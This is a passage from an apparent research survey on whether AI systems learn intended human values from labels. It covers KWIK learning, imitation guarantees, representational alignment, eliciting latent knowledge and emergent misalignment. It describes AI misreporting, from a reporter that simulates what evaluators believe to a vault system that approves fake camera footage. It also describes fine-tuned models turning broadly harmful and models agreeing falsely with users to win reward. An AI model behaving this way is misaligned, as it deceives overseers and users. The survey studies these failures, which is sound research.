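Several replies dispute this last step. Lucius Bushnaq argued that it would be useful for a system to represent even the values that people profess but don't act on. He compared this to how knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. Ebenezer Dukakis thought he could learn what an extraterrestrial species values, and what it finds easy to understand, without using the parts of his own mind that reflect on themselves. Both arguments are reasons to expect a predictive system to represent human values, but they don't show that the system would use that representation to interpret people's labels, which the optimistic argument also needs.

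People's concepts also differ from one another. Martin Randall pointed out in the same discussion that if a couple got a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say they were never married, while Randall would say they were. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how large a difference has to be before it causes serious problems, given that the difference between people and AI systems is one of degree, but nobody in the exchange offered a threshold.

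An alien ontology wouldn't necessarily produce more disagreement. If a system can't represent the intended rule, every rule it considers is wrong, but those rules may still agree about a plan, in which case an ambiguity detector would flag nothing. Disagreement is more likely in Wentworth's realistic version, where the system can represent the intended rule but needs a long description to do so in its internal language.

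How much a long description counts against a rule depends on the examples. If a system halves a rule's prior probability for each extra bit in its description, an intended rule that is 20 bits longer than a rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's prior probability. Twenty labels could make up the difference if each were twice as probable under the intended rule as under the rival. But if both rules predict the same labels, no number of examples will reduce the rival's advantage.

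### How many questions would remove the disagreement?

Disagreement would be less worrying if a system could remove it by asking a manageable number of questions. In the KWIK method, a learner asks a question whenever its remaining hypotheses give different answers. This limits the number of questions, but the limit can be very high.

Some kinds of rule take little data to learn. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) lists several, including the bias of a coin and the probabilities of an *n*-sided die. Another is a score that adds up *n* features with unknown weights. If the human's answers are exact, the learner needs at most *n* of them, because it asks about a plan only when it can't express that plan as a combination of plans it already has answers for, and this can happen only *n* times. If people's values had this form, a model with twice as many relevant concepts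 would need at most twice as many answers.

Other rules that are just as easy to state take far more questions to learn. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) considers rules that pick out a single case. For example, exactly one of 2ⁿ possible plans might be disastrous, and the learner doesn't know which. It has to ask about every new plan until it finds the disastrous one. With *n* = 20, that could take 1,048,575 questions, even though the learner's list of hypotheses included the correct one from the start. The number of questions also grows exponentially for rules of the form "bad if any of these features is present", which is how people often state prohibitions.

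Sayedi and colleagues show that a learner needs far fewer questions if it is allowed one mistake. For each case, their learner counts the hypotheses that support the less popular answer. If there are fewer than √|H| of them, it gives the majority's answer. Otherwise, it asks. Here |H| is the number of hypotheses on the original list. Each question removes at least √|H| hypotheses, and a mistake leaves fewer than √|H|. A refined version needs about √(2|H|) questions, or roughly 1,450 for a list of 2²⁰ hypotheses.

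When only one plan is disastrous, a learner that is allowed one mistake doesn't need to ask any questions. It can call every plan safe until it is wrong, but its one mistake will be approving the disastrous plan. Allowing mistakes to reduce the number of questions is therefore useful for value learning only where no single mistake does irreparable harm.

According to Taylor and colleagues, researchers as of 2016 had efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists and linear rules with few features. The guarantees also assumed that one hypothesis in the set was correct. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed that assumption in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* and found that learning could be substantially slower, even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of labels needed in this *agnostic*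 version may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

### A guarantee for imitation

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a more encouraging result for a system that copies a human demonstrator. Their imitator acts in a world that never restarts, so one mistake can change everything that follows. Their proof doesn't assume that the world or the demonstrator behaves in a regular or predictable way.

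The imitator considers the top set of models of the demonstrator, those with enough weight to pass the threshold α. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two actions, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If the models agree completely, these lowest probabilities sum to 1, so the imitator never asks.

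Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step *t*, |A| the number of possible actions, and *w* the prior probability of the true model. The main bound is

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/*w* + 12).

Because the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, the probability of asking must fall towards zero. The total number of questions can still grow without limit, but the expected number in the first *T* steps grows no faster than *T*^(2/3). If a run is eight times as long, the upper limit on its expected number of questions is only four times as high.

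The true model stays in the top set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. As long as it does, the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also show that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, but this protection is weak. For very rare events, squaring the demonstrator's probability lowers the bound on the imitator's probability only about eightfold.

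These results depend on several assumptions:

- The demonstrator's exact way of acting is among the models the imitator considers. The paper acknowledges that this is infeasible in many realistic settings.
- Whoever sets α can estimate *w* well enough to choose a value far below it. The paper offers no general method for doing so.
- For the result about unlikely events, the world and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it.

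In a simulated travel agency, the method worked far better than the bound suggests. The imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, starting with 531,441 (3¹²) models of the person it was copying. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. That was about 4% of the recommendations, since most steps didn't call for one. If all the models began with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of this length, so the theorem explains almost none of the method's success.

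The guarantee is also for imitation, a less ambitious task than planning. An imitator doesn't search for the best-scoring plan, and it acts alone only where every model in its top set gives some chance that the demonstrator would do the same. This avoids much of the danger from new options and search, but it limits the system to roughly what a person would do. Taylor and colleagues thought it unclear whether imitation could extend to work such as designing a new type of jet engine. Copying an engineer might require a detailed psychological model of that person, which might be much harder to learn than the engineering itself.

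A more capable system's ontology could make the true model either longer or shorter to describe, so *w* can represent both views of capability. If α is a fixed small fraction of *w*, the bound grows roughly as 1/*w*⁴. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of description, making the true model ten bits longer raises the bound by a factor of 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, and making it ten bits shorter lowers the bound by the same factor.

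Demonstrations before the imitator starts acting can also raise the weight of the true model. If half of the rival models confidently predict the wrong action at a step, the true model's weight nearly doubles, and ten such steps would make up for ten extra bits. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda contrast this with a case in which each rival differs from the true model at a different step, so each demonstration removes only one rival. Value hypotheses that differ only on novel plans are even harder to narrow down, because demonstrations in familiar circumstances remove none of them.

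## Do larger models come to share concepts with people and with each other?

The optimistic view assumes that a capable model will have roughly the concepts people have, and that the match improves as models grow. Researchers can't read a network's concepts directly, so they look at how it represents a set of things and compare the pattern with another model's or a person's.

### How researchers compare two systems

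A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation* or *embedding*, which we can picture as a point in space. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of a language model that places "cat" close to "kitten" and far from "truck". The position of "cat" means little by itself, because retraining the network from a different random start would change it. But the distances between points can still match across the two training runs.

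*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares these distances between two systems. Researchers give both systems the same items, measure the distance between every pair of items within each system, and often rank the pairs from closest to farthest. The correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Because the method needs only distances, one of the systems can be a brain or a table of human ratings.

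Other measures use only each item's nearest neighbours. For each item, researchers list the *k* closest items in each system and calculate the share that appears on both lists. The *neighbour overlap* is the average of these shares over all items.

Comparing all pairs and comparing near neighbours can give opposite answers. The words "kind", "polite", "honest", "van", "bus" and "lorry" form 15 pairs. Suppose two systems both place the virtues far from the vehicles and rank the nine pairs that mix the two groups identically, but rank the other six pairs in opposite orders. The correlation over all pairs is still 0.875, although no word has the same nearest neighbour in both systems. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, simulated the reverse case by rearranging five groups while keeping the layout inside each one.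 The correlation was 1.00 among close neighbours but only 0.14 over all pairs.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar claim, that different learners find roughly the same summaries, but Huh and colleagues based their hypothesis on measurements of trained networks.

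In their best-known test, vision models received 1,024 images and language models received the images' captions. If both kinds of model organise the world similarly, images that are neighbours in a vision model should have captions that are neighbours in a language model. The overlap between the two sets of neighbours grew as the language models became more capable.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that larger models can score as more similar just by chance. Larger models usually represent each item with more numbers, which can inflate *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a score that compares the distances between all pairs of items. If a network uses *d* numbers for each of *n* items, the CKA score that two unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers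 often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. They repeat the whole analysis many times this way, including the search for the best layers, and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. A real score *s* becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. With a τ of 0.40, for example, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.17.

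Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The chance level of neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 1% in this test, regardless of network size. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. They call this the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis.

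### Did the correction remove a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself can make a trend disappear. Chance CKA scores are highest in layers whose points vary in many directions, so those layers largely determine τ, even if the best real match is between other layers. If the chance scores of those layers rise quickly enough with model size, the correction can lower larger models' scores so much that the trend vanishes or reverses.

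Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with 17 vision models and searching all layers for the best match.

| Language models | Range of sizes (parameters) | Correlation of CKA with size, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
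| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the correction didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They therefore consider it an open question whether overall layouts converge.

This reply weakens the case against global convergence more than it supports convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, so even a perfect trend would arise by chance one time in six. The results also depend on how researchers preprocess the representations. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, a simpler rescaling method changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00, and even the neighbour-overlap trend, which has held up in more tests, from 0.84 to −0.92.

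A 2026 study by You and colleagues had offered separate evidence of a shared overall layout, using the shortest set of links that connects every item. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour. This measure therefore mostly repeats what neighbour overlap already shows.

The overlap can also be low even when it is rising. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that in much larger collections of captioned images, the vision model and the language model each find a closer match for a given item but stop agreeing on which match is closest. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern with the ten nearest neighbours of each item. The median overlap fell from 9.1% to 0.85% as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images.

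Part of this fall comes from the test becoming harder. The ten nearest neighbours among 16,384 images are much more alike than the ten nearest among 256, so matching them requires finer distinctions. The overlap expected by chance also drops, from 3.9% to 0.06%. The measured overlap therefore rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times it, which is good evidence that the models share some fine structure, but they still had less than 1% of neighbours in common. By contrast, the overlap barely fell for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed.

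### How closely do language models agree?

Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models with one another, including older models such as GPT-2 and newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They correlated the models' ranked distances between sentences from the web, first over all pairs of sentences and then giving weight only to close pairs. The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, about 0.31 when each sentence's neighbourhood contained the closest 20% of the others, and about 0.10 when it contained the closest 0.5%.

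Noise may cause some of this drop, since even a little can reverse the order of two nearly equal distances. The result is also compatible with the trend Gröger and colleagues found, because agreement about neighbours could double as models grow and still be far below agreement about the overall layout. Wu and Khosla didn't test whether either kind of agreement rises with size.

They also checked which features of a sentence the agreement depends on by giving one model the original sentences and the other model versions with many of the same words but a different meaning. Changes like replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18, so the shared pattern does reflect negation. But replacing "The president advised the doctor" with "The doctor advised the president" hardly affected the agreement. For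 sentences like these, the agreement seems to depend mainly on the words and much less on who did what to whom.

The models may still be able to tell the two sentences apart. Wu and Khosla averaged each model's representations over all the words in a sentence, which may blur the roles. Word order mattered in another test, where scrambling one model's sentences cut the correlation from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing them only reduced it to 0.44.

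When both models received lists of made-up words, the correlation was still 0.31, so a good part of the agreement doesn't depend on meaning. But the models agreed about as well within sets of sentences that all meant the same thing (0.50) as across varied sentences (0.48), so their agreement goes beyond broad topics.

### Do models represent things as people do?

There is fairly good evidence that better vision models are closer to people. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, compared image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. They reduced each network's representation of a photograph to 300 numbers, used these to predict activity at each point in the brain, and scored the predictions on photographs they had held back. Brain responses to the same photograph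 vary between viewings, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. In higher visual areas, including ones that respond to human bodies, the median score reached roughly 60% of that limit.

Yu and colleagues used the same method to predict one network's representations from another's. Networks that classified photographs more accurately were better at predicting both brain activity and each other's representations. Both kinds of prediction also improved with the logarithm of the number of parameters (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6). But networks with the same design predicted each other's representations much better than networks with different designs did, so scale and accuracy explain only part of the similarity.

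This measure is less strict than a comparison of distances. The prediction formula can magnify some differences and discard others, so a network can score well without arranging photographs as the brain does.

Yu and colleagues also estimated the number of independent directions in which an image's near neighbours vary, and found fewer in larger networks. This is some evidence against the idea that stronger models draw ever more distinctions, though it comes only from vision models.

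Another approach is to compare judgements. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million choices of the odd one out in sets drawn from 1,854 objects. People, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also processes images, made the choices. Du and colleagues used them to build a 66-dimensional map of the objects for people and for each model. The models' maps closely matched the human one, and many of their dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether an object is related to animals.

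People supplied much of the data that produced these matches. Ramidi and Scharp warn that shared structure may reflect the conditions in which people create text and images rather than meaning itself. That would weaken the case for natural abstractions that any learner would find. The problem matters less for value learning, which aims to match people. But if the match depends on what people have already written and photographed, we have less reason to expect it in situations that nobody has recorded.

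### Emotion and animacy

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on individual kinds of meaning. The study used 766 nouns and verbs from eight stories told in Mandarin. Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated how strongly each word related to ten dimensions, such as space, time, emotion, causality and animacy (whether something is alive).

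Overall, models higher in the ranking organised the ten dimensions more as people did. Their ratings also agreed more closely with human ratings on eight dimensions, while emotion and animacy showed no statistically clear trend.

Hong and colleagues then tested the ratings against brain activity. They used sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields to record a speaker telling the stories and 22 people listening to them. They used each set of ratings to help estimate how the speaker's brain responded to the meaning of the words, then used that estimate to predict the listeners' brain activity. Ratings from each of the five models worked about as well as human ratings.

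The overlap between a model and people was measured as the predictive power of the human ratings alone divided by that of the human and model ratings together. A value of 1 means that the model's ratings add no predictive power to the human ones. Higher-ranked models overlapped more with people on eight dimensions, but not on emotion or causality. The overlap was lowest for emotion.

A low overlap means that a model's ratings help explain brain activity that the human ratings miss, so they aren't necessarily wrong and may capture something real that the average of twenty people's ratings leaves out. Emotion was also the only dimension with a scale from −6 to +6, which may have affected the result. Five models are too few to establish a general rule about model size, especially as OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models. Hong and colleagues ranked them using outside estimates and treat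 the ranking as a rough guide to capability.

### Why these gaps matter for values

Many close value judgements depend on fine distinctions. For example, whether an operation was acceptable may depend on whether the patient agreed to it or merely gave in. Two models could both place these cases close together and far from cases about gardening, yet disagree about which other cases each one most resembles. Comparisons over all pairs mostly measure agreement about broad differences, like the one between surgery and gardening. The weak agreement among near neighbours concerns the finer distinctions on which many close judgements depend.

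The welfare rule and the appearance rule differ over whether a smiling figure is alive and whether it feels happy. These are questions of animacy and emotion, the two dimensions on which the models' ratings didn't clearly move closer to people's as capability rose. But rating single words out of context is a crude test, and any of the five models could probably explain that a puppet has no feelings.

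Even a perfect similarity score would leave some doubt about which concepts two systems share. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. If a state occurs both when someone sees a dog and when they see a horse in poor light, its causes alone don't determine whether it represents "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". Similarly, two networks' distances could match on every ordinary photograph even if one had a concept of happiness and the other only a concept of looking happy. Landau and Keren suggest studying what a network does with an internal state as well as what activates it.

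The premise of the optimistic view is therefore well supported for broad categories, at least between models and people whose data overlap. There is also reasonable evidence that the match improves with capability, especially in vision and in most word ratings. But the evidence is much weaker for fine distinctions and emotion, where a value learner would most need its concepts to match people's.

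## When the training data fit more than one concept, which does a pretrained model learn?

A model can share all of people's concepts and still learn the wrong one from a set of labels. The strongest alternative to the intended rule is the *labelling-process hypothesis*, that "good" means whatever the raters or the data-collection process would label as good. Raters can rule out the appearance rule by labelling a warehouse of puppets as bad, but no label can rule out the labelling-process hypothesis, because it predicts whatever labels the raters give.

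A model that understands people well probably represents both what they value and what they would approve of. It needs both concepts to predict what people write, since whether a customer writes a glowing review depends on what they wanted and what they noticed. Both are natural concepts for a model of people, so a preference for natural concepts doesn't determine which one a learner uses.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a security system that protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. People find many of its plans too complicated to follow, so they judge each plan by the camera footage that the system predicts. Suppose people rate the first three plans below during training, and the fourth is new.

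| Plan | What happens to the diamond | What the raters see | "The diamond is safe" | "The raters would approve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock every door | It stays in place | The diamond | good | good |
| Leave a door open | A thief takes it | An empty stand | bad | bad |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | A thief takes it | An obvious photograph | bad | bad |
| Feed the camera perfect fake footage | A thief takes it | The diamond | bad | good |

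The two rules agree on all three training plans, including one with crude tampering. More examples of tampering that the raters can spot wouldn't distinguish between them.

An ambiguity detector would flag the disagreement about the fourth plan for a human to resolve. But a human who sees only the footage will answer "good", and the learner will then discard the correct rule. The guarantee for KWIK learning assumes that the human makes no errors.

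Errors in the training labels have the same effect. As Christiano and colleagues point out, if a rater ever makes a mistake, training will favour the rule that copies it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong and that a good model of the raters could predict which. A learner that keeps the intended rule has to treat these as random errors at a rate of 1%. That makes the full set of labels about 2⁸¹ times less probable than it is under the labelling-process hypothesis, which predicts every label. If a rule's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its description, the labelling-process hypothesis could be 80 bits longer than the intended rule and still end up more probable. If the mistakes were random, even a perfect model of the raters couldn't predict them, and the labelling-process hypothesis would fit the labels no better than the intended rule.

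### Wentworth's window

Wentworth's hope in *Alignment By Default* depends on something close to this last case. He assumes that any data about what people want are only a proxy for their values. But if the data are noisy enough, they may fit people's values about as well as they fit the process that produced them. A system that used a pretrained model's concept of human values to predict the labels might then never learn to model the raters instead, even though that would score better.

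Wentworth used *window* to mean the narrow range of data that are good enough to point to values but too noisy to reveal how people collected them. He expected most training objectives to miss this window, because even a little data would distinguish those objectives from human values.

By the arithmetic above, the intended rule could lose its lead as labels accumulate. When 1% of labels are predictable mistakes, each label favours the labelling-process hypothesis by an average of about 0.08 bits. If describing the raters takes 40 bits more than describing the values, the intended rule is ahead after 100 labels, about level after 500 and far behind after 1,000.

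Greater capability could also narrow the window. A model that understands people better may need fewer extra bits to describe the raters, and it may find a pattern in mistakes that look random to a weaker model. Its better concept of human values would also make the intended rule easier to describe, but that can't make up for an ever-growing number of predictable mistakes. The calculation assumes a learner that weighs every hypothesis exactly, but real training may stop at a rule that fits well enough.

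### Translating what a model knows or simulating the human

The SmartVault couldn't predict the fake footage unless it represented the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues give the name *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) to the problem of getting a model to report such facts. They consider adding a component called a *reporter*, which reads the internal state of the predicting model and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on its stand?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

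- The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond's location, and reports it.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted footage, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and reports that.

Christiano and colleagues model both the predictor and the human as *Bayes nets*, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and converts the result into the human's terms. The human simulator doesn't use them and fills in the human's net from the footage alone. If the raters made no mistakes in training, both reporters have the same training loss.

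Simplicity seems to favour the direct translator, which needs only a dictionary between two models, over the human simulator, which needs a whole model of how a person reasons. Christiano and colleagues reply that the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the length of the human simulator depends only on the human, so past some point simulating the human takes less code than translating. For example, answering how many people are in a room takes a short translation if the predictor represents solid objects, a longer one if it represents molecules, and perhaps a longer one still if it represents fields.

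They call this example unrealistic and note that the physical world has only finite complexity. They look for any plausible case in which a proposal fails, without estimating how likely that case is. So they show that simplicity might favour the human simulator, not that it usually would.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a larger predictor will keep something close to the human concept of a diamond, and the dictionary will stay short. If the predictor's concepts drift away from ours as it grows, the dictionary will get longer. However, a language model pretrained on human writing has already learned a good deal about how people draw conclusions. The human simulator could reuse that knowledge instead of specifying it from scratch, which weakens the original reason for thinking it the more complex of the two.

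Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising other features of bad reporters. A penalty on computing time might favour the direct translator, which can reuse work the predictor has already done, but only if the training questions were hard enough to make simulating a person slow. Another approach is to compare a reporter's answers across similar situations and treat it as suspicious if it mentions tampering only when people could detect it. A dishonest reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, though Christiano and colleagues think some check might make this much harder than honest translation.

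Another idea is to reward answers that are harder to predict. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could exploit this by treating the predictor's internal state as a random number and using it to pick one of the situations that a human would consider compatible with the footage. Its answers would vary but reveal nothing about the diamond.

### A proof that correct labels may not be enough

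*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems about agents that earn the highest possible training reward under any change to their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every such agent will give the answers the evaluator believes, even when the agent has better information. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* produce an agent that does this.

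They illustrate the case of perfect training labels with a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly. The labels fit both "the code is correct" and "the engineer would call the code correct", but these two concepts give different answers when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Shared concepts therefore can't solve the problem by themselves, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is entirely true. But the result for perfect labels also assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the agents that earn the same reward, and real training methods are more likely to produce some of them than others.

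Researchers call these preferences *inductive biases*. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), pretraining can give a network entirely different biases from those of a network trained from scratch. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by contrast, describes agents that learned simple games by trial and error, without any pretraining on language. The agents did well on levels where the intended goal and a proxy coincided, but when the two differed, some agents competently pursued the proxy instead.

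A pretrained model might do better because it starts with the intended concept, but it could have that concept without acting on it. A language model could probably explain that fake footage doesn't keep a diamond safe, yet still give high ratings to plans that produce the footage. The experiments below measure which concept governs a model's behaviour, and some also examine its internal state, but none involves asking the model to state the rule that people intended.

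### Examples that fit two features

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on two versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They put 16 labelled texts in the model's prompt, chosen so that two features predicted the labels equally well. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could refer to sentiment or to topic. They then asked the models to label 1,200 texts for which the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

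Both versions generally followed sentiment instead of features like length or final punctuation. They differed on tasks with pairs of texts. The base version tended to use shallow clues, such as whether the texts shared words, while the version further trained to follow instructions tended to use the intended relationship, such as whether one sentence followed from the other. Neither showed a clear preference when the task was to identify toxic comments.

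Further training may therefore have changed which interpretation the model used, though the two versions also differed in their pretraining data. Si and colleagues repeated each test with three random sets of examples. They didn't compare models of different sizes, because smaller models often did no better than chance on the harder tasks. The experiment didn't change the models' weights, so its results may not apply to training.

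Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the feature the models had not preferred. Averaged across tasks, an instruction describing the desired feature raised the instruction-trained version's use of it from 30.5% to 54.7% of texts, but hardly affected the base version. Even the instruction-trained version kept using sentiment when instructions or disambiguating examples pointed to punctuation. It could presumably recognise an exclamation mark, so it had both concepts and strongly preferred sentiment.

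### What models learn from narrow data

*Fine-tuning* means training a model further on a smaller set of data. If those data are examples of bad medical advice, they fit several rules, including "give bad medical advice", "give bad advice about anything" and "harm the user". Models often learn something broader than the narrow rule, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident when they fine-tuned a model on insecure code and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Even training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can produce emergent misalignment.

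Li and colleagues studied how far the effect spreads in six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. They used each original model's representations of 822 prompts to measure how far each prompt was from the average of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had another model score how harmful their answers were. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. This overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the layer of each network that worked best.

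The broad reading therefore weakened with distance. It also depended on features unrelated to harm. When Li and colleagues rewrote some of the advice as computer code and some of the code as advice, keeping the content the same, the share of harmful answers fell by 52.5% on average.

Some researchers describe emergent misalignment as a model adopting an evil persona. To test this, Li and colleagues told the original models to act evil. The correlation between harm and distance averaged −0.08 for these models and −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. But the correlations for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, so their average is weak evidence about personas in general.

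Another test gives a better reason to doubt that the models learned a single concept of evil. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave harmful answers to 4.5% of a standard set of questions. When Li and colleagues removed the direction in its internal representations most associated with those answers, the rate fell to 1.3%. When they instead removed from it the corresponding direction found in a model fine-tuned on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. The same original model had apparently learned different things from the two datasets.

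### Do different training runs take the same reading?

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs in which a model learned to give risky financial advice without becoming broadly harmful. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model several times, varying how the step size changed during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better and also behaved better elsewhere. The largest such difference shrank as they tested more questions, and they found no run that was clearly better on both counts.

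So these runs learned much the same concept, unlike the networks D'Amour and colleagues trained, whose behaviour on stress tests varied with the random seed. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the broad solution is easier to learn and more stable than the narrow one. If that holds generally, comparing several runs wouldn't reveal that a narrow solution also fits the data.

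Fine-tuning may also make models more harmful even when the examples don't teach them to be. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers made the models more harmful, and the most upvoted answers did too, though less so. Part of this change may be due to fine-tuning, which can erase some of a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues also mention *weird generalization*, a related effect in which training on other narrow behaviour changes how a model behaves more broadly.

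Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice, then tried to reverse it with safe advice. Just 40 safe examples appeared to restore good behaviour, and further risky examples failed to undo it. But this apparent recovery depended heavily on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and more risky examples made the model harmful again.

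The misaligned models didn't become harmful in every way. Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on a standard test of whether a model helps with dangerous requests. The change mainly affected answers to harmless questions, so "harm the user" describes what the models learned better than "help with anything harmful", though neither description is exact.

None of these three studies isolated the effect of model size. Rao and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues suggesting that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, and that larger models do so more strongly. This tendency could help if pretraining favours the intended concept, but it would make a pretrained preference for the wrong concept harder to correct.

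### Training that rewards agreement

Experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker one test the labelling-process hypothesis more closely. The weaker model's labels contain mistakes, so they fit "what the weaker model would say" better than they fit the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses 2023 work by Burns and colleagues in which the strong model avoided some of its teacher's mistakes but copied others. Giving the strong model extra unlabelled training related to the task reliably helped it recover the true answers. This supports the optimistic claim that a concept is easier to learn from flawed labels if pretraining has made it prominent.

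Harris and colleagues tested a case where the answer that wins approval can be the opposite of the accurate one. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The training reward depended on a number *s*, from 0.5 to 1.5, that represented how much the evaluator likes agreement.

| | Model calls the answer correct | Model calls the answer incorrect |
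|---|---|---|
| User's answer is right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User's answer is wrong | *s* | 1 |

If the values of *s* are spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it. A model that doesn't know *s* would therefore do equally well by checking the sum or by always agreeing with the user.

The rate of false agreement was 47.4% before any of this training and averaged 47.9% across nine runs after ordinary training. The flawed reward therefore didn't create the model's tendency to agree, but it didn't discourage it either.

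Harris and colleagues then trained the model with a description of how suggestible the evaluator was. This removes the tie, because accuracy earns more reward when *s* is below 1 and agreement earns more when it is above 1. When they tested the model with a description of a completely strict evaluator, which it had never seen in training, false agreement fell to 21.6% on average and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Attaching the descriptions at random did not produce these improvements.

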